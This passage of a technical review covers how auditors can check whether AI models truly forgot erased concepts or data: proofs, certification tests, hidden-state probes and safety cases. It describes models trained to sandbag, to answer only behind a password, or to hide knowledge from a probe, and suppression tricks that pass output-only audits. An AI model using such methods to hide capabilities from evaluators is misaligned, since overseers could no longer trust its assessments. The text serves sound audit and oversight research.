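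$$\|\Delta W x\|^2 = x^{\top}\left(\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W\right)x$$

If the developer has erased the concept of a church, the change should act strongly on the vector for "church" and weakly on most others. The full method, TRACER, needs no images. It combines the evidence from all the edited matrices and discounts directions that many words share. It then repeatedly picks the word that explains most of the remaining change, and stops when the leading candidate no longer stands out.

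On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects in at least 94% of models for each of twelve erasure methods, including ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Comparing images from before and after erasure worked much less well. When ESD had erased five objects, this comparison found only 16.2% of them, even though the researchers gave it the number of erased objects.

TRACER would help an outside auditor choose targets when a developer keeps the list of erased concepts secret. But it needs the original weights and a vocabulary that already contains the erased concept, and it returns only the concept's name, without an example of the output. It can't find a dangerous capability that nobody tried to remove, and a change in the weights doesn't show whether the erasure worked.

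### A guarantee that needs no search

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof. Let $A$ be a model retrained without the deleted data and $M$ a model produced by unlearning. Both are random, because training involves chance. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give the usual definition, under which a method achieves $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

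$$e^{-\epsilon}\left(\Pr[A\in T]-\delta\right) \;\le\; \Pr[M\in T] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A\in T]+\delta$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two kinds of model have exactly the same distribution.

The guarantee is strong because it still holds after any further computation on the model. It covers every inversion test, including those that nobody has invented yet, and fine-tuning as well. Suppose a search recovers a deleted text from 2% of retrained models. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it can recover the text from at most $1.105 \times 2\% + 0.1\% \approx 2.3\%$ of unlearned models. (An attacker who also has the old model falls outside the guarantee. The extraction attack that combined an old and a new model worked even after complete retraining.)

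Such a proof is hard to obtain for a large model without retraining it from scratch. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SISA, a design that reduces the retraining needed by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their outputs. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, but this setup must be in place before the original training. Another approach adds random noise to the weights, but enough noise to hide the deleted data can make the model useless. Hsu and colleagues note that many proofs for approximate methods assume that training has a single best solution or settles into a single long-run distribution, which may not hold for complex models. In Yang and Yeung's view, the existing guarantees do not apply to language models in which every weight can change.

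Even a perfect proof of unlearning shows only that the removed data no longer influences the model, which could still produce anything that a model retrained without that data would. This guarantee won't satisfy a regulator who wants the model to be unable to explain a reaction found in standard chemistry textbooks. Feng and colleagues also argue that, for generative models, similarity to a retrained model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient to suppress a target.

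The definition also compares outcomes over many training runs, so two particular models can still disagree about particular inputs. Hsu and colleagues looked for such disagreements by taking small photographs that a classifier was supposed to have forgotten and altering them too slightly for a person to notice. For over 7% of the photographs, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that the retrained model got wrong. An auditor would want to know how often two separately retrained models differ in this way. Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreements are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions, but the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

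### Audits that fail their own reference

Without a proof, an auditor has to set a pass mark. Two 2026 studies used models small enough to retrain, so they could check whether the retrained model passed.

In July, Yang and Yeung reported on nine language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each had five training runs, giving 45 cases. In each case, they taught a model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, and trained a reference model only on the facts to keep. They then produced 820 unlearned models by various methods.

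An unlearned model had to meet three conditions to earn a certificate. It could not predict the forgotten facts significantly better than facts it had never learned. Its loss on the facts to keep could be at most 0.5 nats. Finally, after Yang and Yeung retaught it the forgotten facts, its predictions on other material had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model's. The last condition is based on the idea that relearning should return a model to its original state unless suppression has damaged it.

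Only 3 of the 820 models met all three conditions, but the pass mark was too high for this to be strong evidence against the unlearning methods. The retrained reference met all three in just 1 of the 45 cases. The original models, before any unlearning, failed the condition on the facts to keep in 41 cases because they had never learned those facts well enough.

Yang and Yeung then set new limits relative to the reference and to the variation between repeated retrainings. Under these limits, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases, and the other 30 cases were labelled "uncertified". This result is weaker than it looks, because 29 of the 38 models belonged to the Qwen family, whose retrained versions differed most from one another and which therefore had the loosest limit. With the strictest limit applied to every family, only four models passed.

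Yang and Yeung also tried to fool their own test. They took the original model, with all its knowledge intact, and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten, which can make those answers about 22,000 times less likely. This crude suppression passed every test of the model's outputs in 12 of the 45 cases. They point out that relearning or inspecting the model's internals would expose it, and they limit their certificate to models made by ordinary methods, without any attempt to deceive the auditor.

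An earlier version of the check on forgotten facts could not have failed any model. It ranked the four forgotten facts against four facts that the model had never learned. There are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank highest, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70. Because the researchers were testing up to 20 models at a time, they needed a value below 1/400 to fail a model, so all 820 models passed. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible value was 1/4,845, and the same check failed 498 of the 820 models.

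On the TOFU biographies, Yang and Yeung's method rejected every unlearned model and returned "uncertified". The answers were partly guessable from the style of the other biographies, so even a model retrained without the forgotten authors did much better on them than on unrelated questions. The proposed test with half of the authors should therefore use a comparison model trained on the retained biographies, because comparing against a model trained on no biographies would overstate how much knowledge remains in the unlearned model.

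Gulati and Wunder's November study examined a popular shortcut in which an auditor scores each record for signs that the model trained on it, then checks how well the scores separate deleted records from unseen ones. An AUROC near 0.5, which is chance, is supposed to mean that the model has forgotten the deleted records. For scientific abstracts, the retrained reference had an AUROC of 0.47, as it should. For books, the AUROC was 0.122 on one model and 0.257 on another, so the scores strongly separated deleted books from unseen ones even though neither model had seen the deleted books during fine-tuning.

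The likely cause was that the unseen books came from a different population than the deleted ones. When Gulati and Wunder repeated the second test with unused books from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They changed the books after seeing the problem and tried this on only one model, but the result fits their explanation.

On the abstracts, where the reference behaved properly, they required each unlearned model to score near chance, move at least halfway towards the retrained model on the deleted records without moving much on the others, and keep its general performance. The reference met all three requirements in each of three training runs. No tested setting of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method, SCRUB, did. Four of the seven gradient-ascent settings scored near chance on average, but all four had badly damaged the model, with perplexity (a measure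 of how badly it predicts text) at least 12 times as high on the records it was meant to keep. An auditor who checked only for near-chance scores would have mistaken this damage for forgetting. The results cover small models and a limited range of settings, so they don't show that these methods can never work.

### Reading the hidden states instead

An auditor can also look for the target in a language model's hidden states instead of searching for an output. Goel and colleagues found that the Llama model kept 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. They suggest that a value close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning.

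Goel and colleagues' method doesn't support using a low value to certify a model. They train two simple probes, one on the final hidden layer of each model, to get a lower bound on the information the two models share. A high value is a good reason to reject a model, as they stress, but a low one might mean only that the information was in an earlier layer or in a form a simple probe couldn't read.

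Dingeto's method comes from criminal investigation. In a Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto presents a model with a question and several possible answers, and records the hidden state $x_j$ at the end of each answer. A set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly provides a direction $w$, the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. For a new question, the answer with the highest score

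$$r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

counts as the one that the model recognises.

A multiple-choice test avoids much of the trouble with inversion. The auditor still has to know the right answer, but the prompt also includes wrong answers, so the model can't succeed by copying. Picking one answer out of four takes only 2 bits of information, and nobody optimises the prompt to supply them.

When the models did not know the answer, the method picked the right one about 30% of the time, slightly above chance. It did far better when a model knew the answer but hid it. It was right 85% of the time for a Gemma model trained to underperform, 93% for one that answered properly only after a password, and 90% for one with circuit breakers, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal states when harmful content comes up. After unlearning with RMU, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, compared with 35% for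 unknown questions. The readout was probably still working, because the method was right 75% of the time on a positive control.

Two quite different readouts recover little knowledge after RMU, but they may share a flaw because both use hidden states, which RMU distorts. They would recover little whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only scrambled those states. The studies in which light fine-tuning restored unlearned capabilities make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

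The readout can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Dingeto trained one model both to hide its answers and to keep the readout from detecting them. The readout fell to its level for unknown questions, but with the right trigger the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. A developer who used such a readout as a training target might unintentionally produce the same effect, so an auditor should prefer a readout that was not used in training.

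### How developers argue that a model cannot

Developers already make claims of this kind in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) outlines an argument that a model cannot give significant help with cyberattacks. The argument starts with the ways an attack could cause harm, derives proxy tasks for the skills involved, and ends with the model's results on those tasks.

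Google DeepMind made a similar case about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)*, the case argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that results on proxy tasks indicate Gemini lacks at least one of the two.

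Neither argument appears to use inversion. Proxy tasks are better in one respect, because the tester can check whether a solution works without knowing it beforehand. But a poor result, like any failed search, may mean that nobody found the right way to ask, or that the model underperformed on purpose. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the inability argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should decrease as results approach the danger threshold. A missed capability matters more when the measured score is already close to that threshold.

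*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* gives the example of a claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", supported by the statement that safety training makes it refuse disallowed instructions in the tested scenarios. Those refusals are evidence about ordinary prompts, but they can't support a claim about every possible modification. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot on one novelist's books was enough to make it reproduce long passages by other writers.

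Inversion could be a useful way to look for counterexamples to the claim that no use of the model can bring back the forbidden behaviour. One short prompt that brings it back refutes the claim. Failing to find such a prompt adds some support for the claim, in proportion to how well the search does on positive controls.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report must give readers enough detail to check the assumptions behind its conclusion. It should begin with the exact claim, the model version and the kind of access the auditor had. Gulati and Wunder distinguish between auditors who see only the released model's outputs, those who also have the model from before unlearning, and those who can also inspect weights and gradients. The report should also list the targets, the search methods and their budgets, the detector's error rates, the results on positive and negative controls,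 and how much information the search could have supplied.

A certificate should include every test the auditor ran. Xue and colleagues warn that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a company could publish only the favourable results. Fixing the tests and pass marks in advance, as Yang and Yeung did for their revised certificate, makes such selective reporting harder.

Three verdicts are enough: "present", "not found under the stated conditions" and "undetermined". The last applies if the search misses too many positive controls, if the retrained reference fails the same test, or if the negative control passes about as often as the audited model. Here is how an invented report on the model without churches might look:

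| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | People who can only type prompts will not get a recognisable church |
| Access | Weights of the original and the erased model |
| Targets | 200 pictures of churches, chapels and interiors |
| Random test | 3,000 ordinary prompts with random seeds, no churches |
| Search | 200 automated searches for prompts of up to 20 tokens, no churches |
| Detector | Recognised 95% of churches in a sample checked by hand |
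| Positive control | Same search on a model that only blocks the word "church", 170 successes in 200 |
| Negative control | Same search on a model trained without churches, no successes in 200 |
| Information supplied | At most 312 bits per prompt |
| Not tested | Chosen seeds, learned word embeddings, fine-tuning |
| Verdict for typed prompts | Not found; with 95% confidence, ordinary prompts produce a church less than 0.11% of the time |
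| Verdict for public weights | Undetermined |

A developer could cite this report when offering the model through an API. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need an audit that also covers the inputs and changes the report lists as untested, and that compares the model with one trained without churches.
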